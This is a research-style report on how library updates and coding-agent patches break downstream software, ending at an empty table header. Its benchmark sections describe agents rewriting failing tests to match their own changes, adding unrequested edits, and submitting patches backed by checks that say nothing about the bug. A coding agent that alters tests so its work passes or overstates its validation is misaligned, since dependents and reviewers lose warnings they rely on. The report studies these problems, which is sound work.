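# How code changes made by AI agents break downstream software

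## What does it mean to break downstream software?

A software package is a bundle of reusable code that its maintainers publish for other programs to use. Programmers usually install a package to parse dates or draw a random item from a list, rather than write that code themselves. An install command downloads the package from a public registry. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm (the name of both the registry and its command-line tool), Java programmers use Maven Central, and Python programmers use PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in 2025. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports 9.8 trillion downloads that year across these three registries and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, though automated and redundant downloads inflate the figure.

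A project that uses a package is a dependent of that package, or a "client" in many papers. The package is upstream and the dependent is downstream. Each project lists the packages it needs, its direct dependencies, in a file such as `package.json` for npm or the POM file for Maven. Those packages have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the install command also fetches and which the project's developers may never have heard of. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, describes applications that depend on dozens or hundreds of packages in this way. A project's code can also call functions from a transitive dependency that the project never declared, as 61% of dependents did in one Maven study that the review cites.

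### Version numbers, ranges and lockfiles

The version number is the usual way to tell a safe package update from a risky one. Semantic versioning (SemVer) is a convention, first written by GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner, that gives each version three numbers, as in 3.10.1. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, maintainers raise the last number (patch) for compatible bug fixes, the middle number (minor) for compatible new features, and the first number (major) for incompatible changes. "Compatible" here means compatible with the public API (application programming interface), the functions and other entry points that the maintainers have declared for outside use. Versions below 1.0.0 carry no promise of stability.

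No one enforces the convention. npm recommends it to publishers, but maintainers judge for themselves whether a release is compatible, and they are often wrong.

Dependents rely on that judgement because many of them accept a range of versions. In npm's notation, `~1.0.4` accepts later patch releases, `^1.0.4` also accepts minor releases, and `*` accepts anything. npm writes the caret form into `package.json` by default when a programmer installs and saves a package. A Maven project names one version of each dependency or gives a range such as `[1.0, 2.0)`, meaning 1.0 or later but below 2.0. If a range is too tight, a project can't upgrade one package without waiting for new releases of others. A project with too loose a range assumes it will be compatible with versions that nobody has written yet. When lodash, a JavaScript package of small helper functions, reached version 3, its maintainers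 moved the dependencies of its modular packages from tilde to caret ranges so that, according to lodash's *Releases* page, users would get updates without having to worry about them.

A lockfile limits this drift by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, including transitive ones, so that colleagues and servers install the same code. In JavaScript projects, the lockfile is usually npm's *package-lock.json*. It applies only to the project at the root of the installation, because npm leaves the file out when a maintainer publishes a package and ignores any copy it finds deeper in the tree. A library's maintainers may therefore test against one set of transitive dependencies while its users install another.

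### When a change counts as breaking

A breaking change is a change to a package that can make existing dependents fail or behave wrongly. The change is syntactic if it alters the interface, for instance by removing a function or adding a required argument, and behavioural if it leaves the interface intact but alters what the code does when it runs. For Java, *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) draws a finer distinction between source compatibility, which the compiler checks when a programmer rebuilds a dependent; binary compatibility, which the Java runtime checks when it links code that nobody has rebuilt; and behavioural compatibility, which only running the program can check. Additions can also break dependents. If a library adds an abstract method to a Java interface, every dependent class that implements the interface has to supply that method before it will compile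 again.

A change to lodash's `_.sample` function, which picks random elements from a list, is a small example of a behavioural break. In version 3.10.1, `_.sample(list, 3)` returned an array of three elements. In version 4.17.21, it ignores the 3 and returns a single element, and a separate function, `_.sampleSize`, does the old job. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of this upgrade on hubot-coffeepoll, a chat-bot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. The plugin's call still runs after the upgrade, because JavaScript does not check how many arguments a function receives, but it returns one object where the plugin's code expects an array. The plugin then stores an empty list of candidate venues and fails six tests. The failing checks and their stack traces (the lists of calls in progress at the moment of failure) name only the plugin's test file and do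 not mention lodash.

If the two programs had been written in Java, the compiler would have rejected the outdated call and flagged the line, because the function in Lodash's version 4 no longer takes a count. So the boundary between syntactic and behavioural breaks depends partly on the language. Researchers have also studied behavioural breaks less. Of the 21 studies in Chen and colleagues' review that deal with the nature of breaking changes, 18 examine syntactic breaks and 9 examine behavioural ones. The reviewers attribute the gap to measurement, because a tool can list the differences between two interfaces, but finding a change in behaviour takes manual inspection or a suitable test.

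Lodash's maintainers followed the convention here. According to the documentation in Lodash's code, `_.sampleSize` was added in version 4.0.0, so the change to `_.sample` very probably came in the same release. That was a major release, and the maintainers warned in its notes that it had more breaking changes than any earlier release and referred readers to the changelog for the full list. A project with the range `^3.10.1` would never have received version 4 automatically. But projects that stayed on version 3 lost support in January 2016, the month support for version 4 began, according to Lodash's *Version Support* page.

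The plugin relied on documented behaviour. The comments in Lodash's version 3 code describe the count argument and give an example of its use. Dependents also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright: once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

Their example is the hash-based set, a container whose items have no guaranteed order. People still write programs that work only with the order they happen to get, usually by accident. A programmer runs the code and sees the right answer, but can't tell from the run which parts of the result the maintainers meant to guarantee. The maintainers may later have good reasons to change the order, such as a faster algorithm or a defence against attacks that exploit predictable hashing. Some languages deliberately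 shuffle the order so that nobody can depend on it. Google's engineers report that some code now uses the shuffling as a makeshift random-number generator and would break if the shuffling stopped.

Whether a change breaks anything therefore depends on how dependents use the code, whereas semantic versioning classifies a change by whether it keeps a declared contract. A patch that corrects a bug keeps the contract but may still break a dependent whose code compensates for the bug. Deleting a public function that nobody calls violates the contract and requires a new major version, even though no program fails. Ochoa and colleagues found that most breaking changes in Maven Central affect code that no dependent uses, and a study in Chen and colleagues' review found that other libraries never call 87% of the average library's public methods. Yet about 5% of Maven dependents use internal functions,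 which maintainers have marked as off limits. Maintainers have no easy way to see which functions dependents use, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be why popular methods break about as often as obscure ones.

Ochoa and colleagues call a change breaking if dependents that use the altered code *might* fail, while Chen and colleagues' review defines a breaking change as one that *causes* existing code to fail. One release can contain dozens of breaking changes under the first definition and none under the second, so the definition matters a good deal when comparing rates from different studies.

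### From a change to harm

Five things have to happen before an edit in one repository does harm in another.

1. The change is incompatible. Some call that used to work in one way now works in another, or fails. In lodash, `_.sample` stopped honouring its second argument.

2. The maintainers release it. Until then the change sits in the repository, where they can still amend or withdraw it at little cost. Semantic versioning forbids altering a version once it is out, so any later correction has to be a further release, which dependents must adopt in their turn.

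3. A dependent adopts the release. Its range, its lockfile and its developers' habits settle when, and the delay can be long: in npm a break may surface in a dependent well after its release, when the install command next works out which versions satisfy the ranges. The release can also arrive through an intermediary. SemVer's rules treat a package's update of its own dependencies as compatible so long as its public API stays the same, so a project at the end of the chain can receive a breaking change two levels up while every version number it watches looks harmless.

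4. The dependent uses the affected part. Most projects that install lodash and never call `_.sample` with a count would have nothing to fear from this particular change.

5. The failure comes to someone's attention, or it stays silent. A compiler reports many syntactic breaks at once. JavaScript and Python have no separate compilation step, so most breaks in those languages appear only when the program runs, and a behavioural break in any language may produce no error at all. When scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning package, changed the default value of one setting, the accuracy of a classifier in one documented example went from 0.05 to 0.82. That was an improvement, but a default can move results the other way just as quietly. The coffee-poll plugin had tests that checked the list of venues. Without them, its users would have found the fault when a poll came up empty.

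Local tests are kept in a package's own repository and check that package before release. They can detect only one of the five steps, the incompatibility, and that only in part. A local test catches a change only if it checks the behaviour that changed, and maintainers are least likely to have tested behaviour they never meant to promise. When the change is deliberate, they rewrite the test along with the code. In their work on repairing broken dependents, Chen and colleagues search the differences between two versions of a library for these revised tests, because they show the new behaviour most plainly. If all the local tests pass, the package does what its maintainers now want, as far as they thought to check. Adoption, use and failure all happen in other people's projects. The six tests that failed after the lodash upgrade belonged to the plugin, so lodash's maintainers would not ordinarily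 have run them.

Such changes now come from coding agents as well as people. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes to a code repository with little step-by-step direction. One of the simplest is mini-swe-agent, which Chen and colleagues used in their repair experiments. Its only tool is a shell, the text interface in which programmers type commands. A language model uses the shell to read the project, edit it, run the tests and try again, for at most 100 steps in those experiments. Agents commonly deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. Many projects automatically run their local tests on every pull request, so the reviewer sees the test result alongside the patch.

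Passing local tests is equally weak evidence that a patch is safe for dependents whether a person or an agent wrote it. But people and agents may differ in what they change, what they leave untested and how closely anyone reviews their work. The main question is whether agent-written changes that pass local tests break dependents more or less often than human-written ones, or in different ways. A Second question is which checks, run across many projects, would catch the breakage.

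## How often do library updates break their dependents?

A breakage rate for coding agents means little without a human rate to compare it with. Researchers have measured human rates in several ecosystems, and nearly all their data predate coding agents. The Maven figures below end in 2018, the npm figures in 2020 and the Go figures in early 2023. Their main results range from under 3% to over 50%. Much of this range comes from what each team counted and what it divided by, though the ecosystems also differ.

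### Maven

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, made the first large count of breaking changes in Java libraries. They ran the comparison tool Clirr on each pair of successive versions in a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central, which contained 144,934 compiled packages from 22,205 libraries. Clirr lists the differences between two public interfaces and treats 23 kinds as breaking, such as a removed method or a changed return type. About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change, and minor releases contained them as often as major ones.

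The researchers also estimated how much rework breaking changes cause for dependents. They inserted breaking changes one at a time into the old version of a library, recompiled its dependents and counted the new compiler errors. From these counts, they concluded that the amount of rework is significant.

Ochoa and colleagues repeated the study and rejected both conclusions. They examined 119,879 upgrades, each a step from one version to the next, and found that 83.4% complied with semantic versioning. But they also changed the method. They kept only libraries with at least one dependent outside the library's own group; 83% of the packages in the 2011 snapshot have no such dependent. They replaced Clirr, the least sound of nine such tools in an earlier comparison, with the newer japicmp. They ignored changes to code that maintainers had marked as unstable. They also put maintenance releases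 in their proper order, so that a late fix to version 2 no longer looked like an upgrade from version 3.

To see how much of the difference came from the method, they applied it to both the 2011 snapshot and one from September 2018.

| Upgrades with at least one breaking change | Raemaekers and colleagues, data to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, data to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
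| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| Below version 1.0.0 | not counted | 39.3% | 26.7% |
| All | 30.0% | 32.2% | 22.0% |

On the 2011 data, the two teams got nearly the same result for minor and patch releases combined. The new method mainly changed the result for major releases, which broke the interface much more often than the other releases, as expected under semantic versioning. The fall to 20.1% came from adding seven more years of data. The share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change dropped from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Semantic versioning dates only from about 2010, so maintainers could hardly have followed it in the earliest years.

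The 83.4% includes every major upgrade and every upgrade below version 1.0.0, whether or not it contains a breaking change, because semantic versioning allows breaking changes in those upgrades. For a project that accepts minor and patch releases automatically, the 20.1% is more useful because it is the share of such releases that contain a breaking change.

Researchers disagree more sharply about the harm to dependents. Ochoa and colleagues suspect that the injection method exaggerated it, because removing one method from a library usually forces further edits inside the library, and those edits affect dependents too. They wrote a tool, Maracas, that searches a dependent's compiled code for uses of anything that changed. In 15,701 cases drawn at random from 293,817 dependents, they found that 1,237 (7.9%) would break on moving to the next release. The rate was 16.8% for libraries below version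 1.0.0, 11.7% for major upgrades, 7.8% for minor ones and 5.0% for patches.

The 7.9% is a prediction, since nobody performed the upgrades. Maracas's results matched the Java runtime's on almost all of 345 test cases, so the figure is probably sound for the breaks it covers. It includes only failures to link compiled code, not behavioural breaks.

Projects that put off upgrading have to move through several versions at once, and the risk of breakage accumulates. In a Maven study by Jayasuriya and colleagues, which a review by Chen and colleagues summarises, 4.35% of updates to the adjacent version broke the dependent, compared with 11.58% of updates to the latest version.

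### npm

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, counted actual breaks. They randomly sampled 384 of the roughly 410,000 npm packages that had tests and listed a repository. For every release in which a dependency had changed, they restored the package's code from that release, chose a version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) from the same period, installed the dependencies and ran the package's tests. Of the 3,230 releases they tested, 1,276 failed.

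A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure, so the researchers investigated all 1,276 failing releases by hand, reading error logs, adding print statements and trying earlier and later versions of the suspected dependency. The package's own code caused 479 of the failures. Another 261 had external causes, such as a web service that no longer existed, and 86 remained unexplained. A change in a dependency had broken the other 450 releases, or 13.9% of all releases tested.

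Those 450 releases belonged to 45 packages, or 11.7% of the sample. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. This figure counts packages that broke at least once in their history, so it doesn't measure the risk of any one update. A smaller share of the dependencies in the sample, 51 of 1,909 (2.6%), had introduced such a break. A typical package in the sample had nine direct dependencies, so a few careless releases can affect many projects.

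One of these breaks came from socket.io, a package for live connections between browsers and servers. Version 1.4.0 began storing its open connections in an object with named entries instead of a list. Karma, a popular tool for running tests in browsers, relied on the list and stopped working. Its maintainers published a fix within a day, but npm served about 146,000 downloads of Karma in that time.

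Minor and patch releases, which should have been safe, caused 56 of the 64 separate cases in the study, 28 each (43.75%). Pre-releases caused five and major releases three. The study covered updates that npm's version ranges let in automatically, and those ranges mostly exclude major releases, so the counts don't show that minor releases are riskier than major ones. The three major releases got in through a dependency of a dependency.

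Transitive dependencies caused 37 of the 64 cases, or 57.8%. Some of these breaks required a combination of two changes. In November 2015, an update to ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and the packages that used it kept working. In August 2018, an update to broccoli-plugin tightened a check on the objects it accepted. When Venturini and colleagues installed a third package, ember-cli-chartjs, in April 2020, npm pulled in both changes and the installation failed.

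The same example suggests that the transitive share may be too high. The researchers pinned each direct dependency to the version a developer would have received on the day of the release, but they deleted the lockfiles and let npm choose the transitive versions in 2020. Old releases therefore ran with transitive dependencies that could be years newer than the releases themselves. The 57.8% is a better estimate for someone who installs an old release today than for someone who installed it when it came out.

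### Python

In *How Do Python Framework APIs Evolve?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted individual changes, not releases, in six popular PyPI frameworks: TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn, Pandas, Flask and Django. They loaded 288 releases, listed the public classes, methods and fields in each, and compared every list with the next. Of the 1,094,359 differences, about 51% were breaking by their rules, and more than nine in ten of those were removals. They compare this with a Java study by Xavier and colleagues, in which 28.0% of changes were breaking.

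The counting method pushes the Python figure towards 50%. When a maintainer moves a function to another module, the method counts one breaking removal and one non-breaking addition. If a release only moved functions between modules, exactly 50% of its changes would therefore count as breaking. The series also includes alpha versions and release candidates, in which maintainers are still free to change the API.

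Zhang and colleagues report in their conference slides that breaking changes affected 53.6% of dependents, compared with 2.5% in the Java study. The choice of packages affects this figure. An application built on Django or TensorFlow calls the framework throughout its code, so a change almost anywhere in the framework could affect it. The projects in the sample were also the most starred on GitHub for each framework. The 53.6% is good evidence that large, fast-moving frameworks are hard to keep up with, but weak evidence about the thousands of small, single-purpose packages on PyPI.

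The researchers also examined 409 compatibility problems in dependents. Most ended in a crash. Python could not find an attribute in 48.1% of cases, received the wrong arguments or types in 31.4% and could not import a module in 14.2%. The researchers found these problems through bug reports and code fixes, which probably over-represents crashes because people report what they notice. A broader sample of packages would need an automatic comparison tool such as AexPy, which detects both documented and undocumented breaking changes in Python libraries, according to *PCART* (2024).

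### Go

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected 124,532 versions of Go libraries from GitHub and 532,832 versions of programs that use them. As in Maven, most upgrades (86.3%) complied with semantic versioning, and 28.6% of minor and patch upgrades contained a breaking change. Dependents used the code affected by only 3.1% of the 363,428 breaking changes, but 33.3% of dependents were exposed to at least one.

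Both can be true because the first figure is a share of changes and the second is a share of programs. Deleted functions made up 36.2% of breaking changes in Go, but dependents used only 0.6% of them. Methods added to an interface made up only 8.4% of the changes, but 45.4% of the affected programs ran into at least one.

The 33.3% (50,485 of 151,589 programs) also covers only programs that depended on a library whose next minor or patch release contained a breaking change, whereas Maven's 7.9% includes programs whose libraries made a clean release. If programs are spread evenly over clean and breaking releases, an average minor or patch upgrade in Go affects roughly 28.6% × 33.3%, or 9.5%, of dependents. That is much closer to Maven's 7.8% for minor upgrades and 5.0% for patch upgrades.

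Even the 9.5% figure reflects how many programs could break more than how many do, because Li and colleagues' tool flags any program that refers to a changed type. Adding a method to an interface, for example, harms only the programs that implement that interface. Another 37.2% of the affected programs used a constant whose value had changed, and such programs usually still compile.

### From a breaking change to a broken project

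These studies measure different stages between a code change and a failure. Maven's 20.1% is the share of releases that contain a breaking change. Go's 3.1% is the share of changes that at least one dependent uses. Maven's 7.9% covers cases where the dependent was judged to fail, assuming that every dependent takes the upgrade. Only Venturini and colleagues counted failures they had observed in tests.

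Chen and colleagues' review includes a study of Pharo, a Smalltalk programming environment, in which API changes could have affected 61% of dependents, but only 5% changed their code in response. Some of the others never used the changed part, and some never upgraded. In another study from the review, projects ignored 69% of the new releases of the libraries they used.

The expected number of broken projects is a product of four terms:

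broken projects = dependents × share that adopt the release × share of adopters that use the changed part × share of those users that fail

In an invented example, a package has 10,000 direct dependents, and its maintainers release a version with one breaking change. Within a week, 40% of the dependents (4,000) adopt the new version. Of these, 3% (120) use the changed part, and half of those use it in a way that no longer works, so 60 projects break.

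A researcher could truthfully report that this release broke 0.6% of all dependents, 1.5% of those that upgraded, or 50% of those that used the changed part. If the same change had affected a function that 30% of upgraded projects use, it would have broken 600 projects. A week is a realistic window because upstream maintainers who repaired a break in Venturini and colleagues' sample took a median of seven days.

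The formula covers one layer of the dependency tree. If some of the 60 broken projects are libraries, their dependents need the same calculation, with separate adoption rates. The formula also gives only an average, while most breaking changes harm no projects and a few harm hundreds.

The rates above also can't be compared directly with rates for agents' pull requests, because they are per release, and a release usually combines several pull requests. Suppose a release contains ten pull requests, each with an independent 2.5% chance of including a breaking change. About 22% of such releases would include at least one breaking change, which is also Maven's overall rate. An agent with a rate of 2.5% per pull request would therefore be no safer than the people behind those releases, even though their rate per release is about nine times as high.

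### Causes and silent changes

The Maven, npm and Python studies are among the 97 in Chen and colleagues' review, which also covers why maintainers make breaking changes. In April 2026 the reviewers searched three databases of computer science papers and found 2,750 candidates. The first author screened titles and abstracts, using the language model Claude Opus 4.7 for a first opinion on each, and then read 55 papers in full. Fifty qualified, and the reviewers found 47 more by following references and later citations. Two reviewers coded the findings independently and settled their differences by discussion.

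One review concludes that maintainers break interfaces more often while tidying up code than while adding features. In a study of 59 breaking changes in Java, 29% simplified the interface, 24% made the code easier to maintain and 32% made way for new features. The review reports the same pattern in npm, where another study attributed 61.8% of 1,519 breaking changes to better interface design, 30.9% to the removal of redundant code and 7.3% to clearer names. But these three categories add up to 100% and don't include new features, so only the 59 Java changes support the comparison.

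If the pattern holds, a programmer who mostly restructures code will break more interfaces than one who mostly fixes bugs, whatever their skill, so the type of work matters when comparing authors. Some breaks are also mistakes. When researchers quizzed Java developers on whether particular changes were compatible, the developers got only about 60% of the answers right.

The review claims that transitive dependencies cause most of the breaks that reach dependents in both npm and Maven, but its evidence supports this only for npm. The npm figure is 57.8%, from Venturini and colleagues. The Maven figure in the review's table is 20.36%, from Jayasuriya and colleagues, which is the largest share of any cause in their study but far from a majority. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the ecosystems, since Maven projects seldom use version ranges and their transitive dependencies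 change version less often.

Behavioural changes are probably the biggest omission from all these rates. The Maven, Python and Go studies compared interfaces, so they could not detect them. Behavioural changes may well be the most common kind of breaking change, as they made up 68.1% of the 1,519 in the npm study. Detected failures are much rarer. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) cites research on Maven in which 2.30% of version updates had behavioural changes that made dependents' tests fail. This low figure could mean that most behavioural changes do no harm or that tests miss most of the harm.

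A Java study by Mostafa and colleagues, also in the review, at least partly supports the second explanation. Of the 296 behavioural incompatibilities they classified, 54.7% made a method return something different, 35.5% made it raise different errors or crash, and 9.8% left different data in memory or had some other side effect. About 36% of the 296 were hard to catch because a test would have had to inspect a complicated result or the program's internal state. These hard cases caused 60 (54%) of 112 real bugs that they traced to behavioural changes.

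Changed defaults are even harder to notice. Montandon and colleagues identified 93 of them in three Python data-science packages, 77 of them in scikit-learn, including the one that altered a classifier's accuracy. They judged 35% of scikit-learn's dependents and 21% of Pandas' to be vulnerable. These percentages again measure exposure, and nobody knows how many of those projects produced wrong results.

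Venturini and colleagues' method would miss such a project unless the project's own tests happened to check the affected result. If only 20 of the 60 broken projects in the invented example had such a test, their method would detect only those 20.

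## Why can an agent's patch pass local tests and still do harm?

Local tests cover only the cases that maintainers thought to check, often because they had just written a feature or fixed a bug. Even several thousand tests don't check most of the ways people can use a package.

Suppose the tests of a date library cover 40 date formats. A patch makes the parser faster, and all 40 tests still pass. But a downstream program has been sending dates with a trailing space, which the old parser happened to accept and the new one rejects. The tests don't catch this because the maintainers never thought to test a trailing space.

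Most evidence on how often agents write such patches comes from benchmarks, where researchers can compare an agent's patch with a developer's fix for the same problem.

### How benchmarks score a patch

SWE-bench, the most popular of these benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a real pull request that resolved a reported issue. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. As Epoch AI describes, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the result:

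- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developer's fix. They check for regressions, things that worked before the change and fail after it.

A patch counts as a solution if it passes both sets of tests. Both sets come from the package's own repository, and neither includes tests from projects that depend on the package. A patch to scikit-learn could therefore break many dependent projects and still count as a solution.

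The tests also come from a pull request in which a developer was checking one particular fix. Such tests can be too lax, and OpenAI notes that they can also be too strict and reject a valid fix that works differently.

### Comparing agents' patches with developers' patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how lax the tests in SWE-bench Verified are. They examined 877 patches that had passed these tests. The patches came from three agents of early 2025, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

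SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer edited in the original pull request. When Wang and colleagues also ran the remaining test files, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developer's patch passed. One of the 68 changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format, which made the encoding incompatible with Django's existing decoder for that format. A project that runs its full test suite on every pull request would catch these 68.

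The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that the full suite misses. It uses differential testing, which runs the same input through two versions of a program and compares the results. PatchDiff traces the existing tests to find the functions through which they reach the patched code. It selects up to ten of these functions and gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code. The model writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other, with ten attempts per function and up to two rounds of repairs. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

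PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full developer suites had missed 215 of the 260.

One of the differences was in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics package. A user had reported that creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were integers. The developer corrected the faulty check, while CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The reported error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. A dependent that relied on the error to catch bad input would go on to use the invalid point.

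A patch can differ from the developer's and still be right, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. Of the 22, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, 6 only partly resolved it, 3 made irrelevant changes and 2 contained plain coding errors. The full test suites would have caught half of the 22.

For the other 51 patches, the researchers couldn't tell, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed. One such issue concerned saving Matplotlib figures. When a program reloads a saved figure, the figure's canvas attribute is empty with the agent's patch but still available with the developer's. Nobody had promised either behaviour, but a program that uses the canvas after reloading would work only with the developer's patch.

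Wang and colleagues extrapolate that about 11.0% of all test-passing patches were wrong. This estimate counts none of the 51 uncertain cases as wrong, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%.

The agents also tended to change more than the developers had, and each unrequested change is another that could break dependent software. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from a change that only the agent had made, compared with 4 where only the developer had made it. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of such additions.

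PatchDiff can miss downstream harm in two ways. It examines only functions that the package's own tests call, so it misses those that only dependents use. It also compares the agent's patch with the developer's patch, not with the previous release, which dependents are upgrading from. If both patches change the same behaviour in the same way, PatchDiff reports no difference, even though the change may break dependents.

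### Newer agents and stronger tests

Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, but wrong patches still pass tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen the tests for the same 500 tasks. The models wrote tests for code near each patch that the existing tests didn't run. They also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed every existing test, then wrote tests to catch them.

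Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, some of them from late 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one Django task, the patch had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. Those patches would fail for any project whose settings store the password as a number.

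The 19.8% may be somewhat too high, because some of the tests may still reject valid patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the developer's patch, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. The two teams tested patches in different ways, so the difference between this figure and Wang and colleagues' 11.0% isn't evidence that agents have got worse.

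Stronger tests also miss wrong patches. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), the researchers turned examples of wrong behaviour into new tests, then discarded any test that rejected a patch they weren't sure was wrong. The remaining 493 tests caught 264 of 484 wrong patches.

Human reviewers also find problems in patches that pass tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, failure to resolve the issue and damage to other code in the same repository. The study provides no direct evidence about harm to dependents. The agents also had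 only one attempt and could not respond to feedback, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations behind.

### Tests that agents write

An agent could make up for weak local tests by writing better ones. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by five agents to GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

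| Agent | Share touching tests, July 2025 | Share of bug fixes touching tests, whole period | Median test lines changed per other line changed, where tests changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 58% | 36% | 0.61 |
| Claude Code | 55% | 45% | 0.42 |
| GitHub Copilot | 44% | 46% | 0.87 |
| Devin | 34% | 40% | 0.56 |
| Cursor | 23% | 27% | 0.42 |

These figures measure testing activity but not the quality of the tests. They also combine new tests with edits to old ones, which can have opposite effects. If a patch makes an old test fail and the agent rewrites the test to match, the pull request still counts as touching tests, even though the agent has removed a warning that dependents might have needed. Haque and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the table can't show whether agents test more than people do.

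New tests can repeat a mistake in the code when the same author writes both, because the author chooses the result each test expects. If an agent misreads an issue and writes code that returns zero for an empty list, where users need an error, its test will probably expect zero too, and the wrong code will pass.

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a finding by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis that tests generated after exposure to incorrect code detect fewer faults than tests generated independently. It also cites Hora and Robbes, who found that agents use more mocks than other authors. A mock stands in for a real component, so a test that replaces a database with a mock can pass even if the code no longer works with the real database.

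In an experiment from July 2026, Xu and Wu tested whether the checks an agent runs on its patch show that the bug is fixed. They had GPT-5.6 Sol work on 110 issues and recorded every check it ran after its first edit. They then repeated each check on the original buggy code, the agent's code and the developer's fix. A check that also passes on the buggy code can't show that the bug is gone. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch supported only by such checks.

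In other runs, the researchers told the agent whether each passing check also passed on the buggy code. The share of runs with only uninformative checks fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder. The agent resolved about two-thirds of the issues either way, so having more informative checks didn't noticeably improve its patches.

Many of the checks that reveal nothing about the bug are the useful ones for dependents, because a check that passes on both the old and new code shows that the patch preserved one piece of existing behaviour. Of the 1,171 checks that were uninformative about the bug, 1,141 also passed on the developer's fix. Xu and Wu's result is therefore bad news for bug fixing but fairly neutral for compatibility, which depends on which existing behaviours the checks cover. They didn't measure that coverage.

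In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents' tests can tell correct patches from wrong ones. They had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for 619 issues in ten programming languages, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected fewer of the wrong patches (74.1%) but accepted more of the correct ones (76.5%).

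Lu and colleagues' main score is much stricter. A set of tests must fail on the buggy code, pass on the developer's fix, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, meeting this standard on 9.2% of issues. That figure understates how useful the tests are, because one misjudged patch out of an average of about 133 per issue was enough to fail, and the researchers had already removed the issues that agents found easy.

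One issue in Caddy, a web server, called for a setting that would accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test accepted a wrong patch because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check. The test also rejected a correct patch because it required an error when the setting was empty, though neither the issue nor the official tests require one.

Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, which are also local, so a patch that passes them but breaks dependents counts as correct. If an agent wrote a test that caught the break, the test would be scored lower for rejecting a patch labeled correct.

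### Security patches

Users are often urged to install security patches at once, so an accidental change in behaviour can spread faster in a security patch than in an ordinary one. In the paper *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), researchers at the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six newly disclosed vulnerabilities.

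The six vulnerabilities were in Linux, Chrome, ActiveMQ, Exim, Spring AI and Gemini CLI, and fixing each one required changes in several places. Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the first two rows of this table and a combined 53.9% for the others. TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down that combined figure.

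| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
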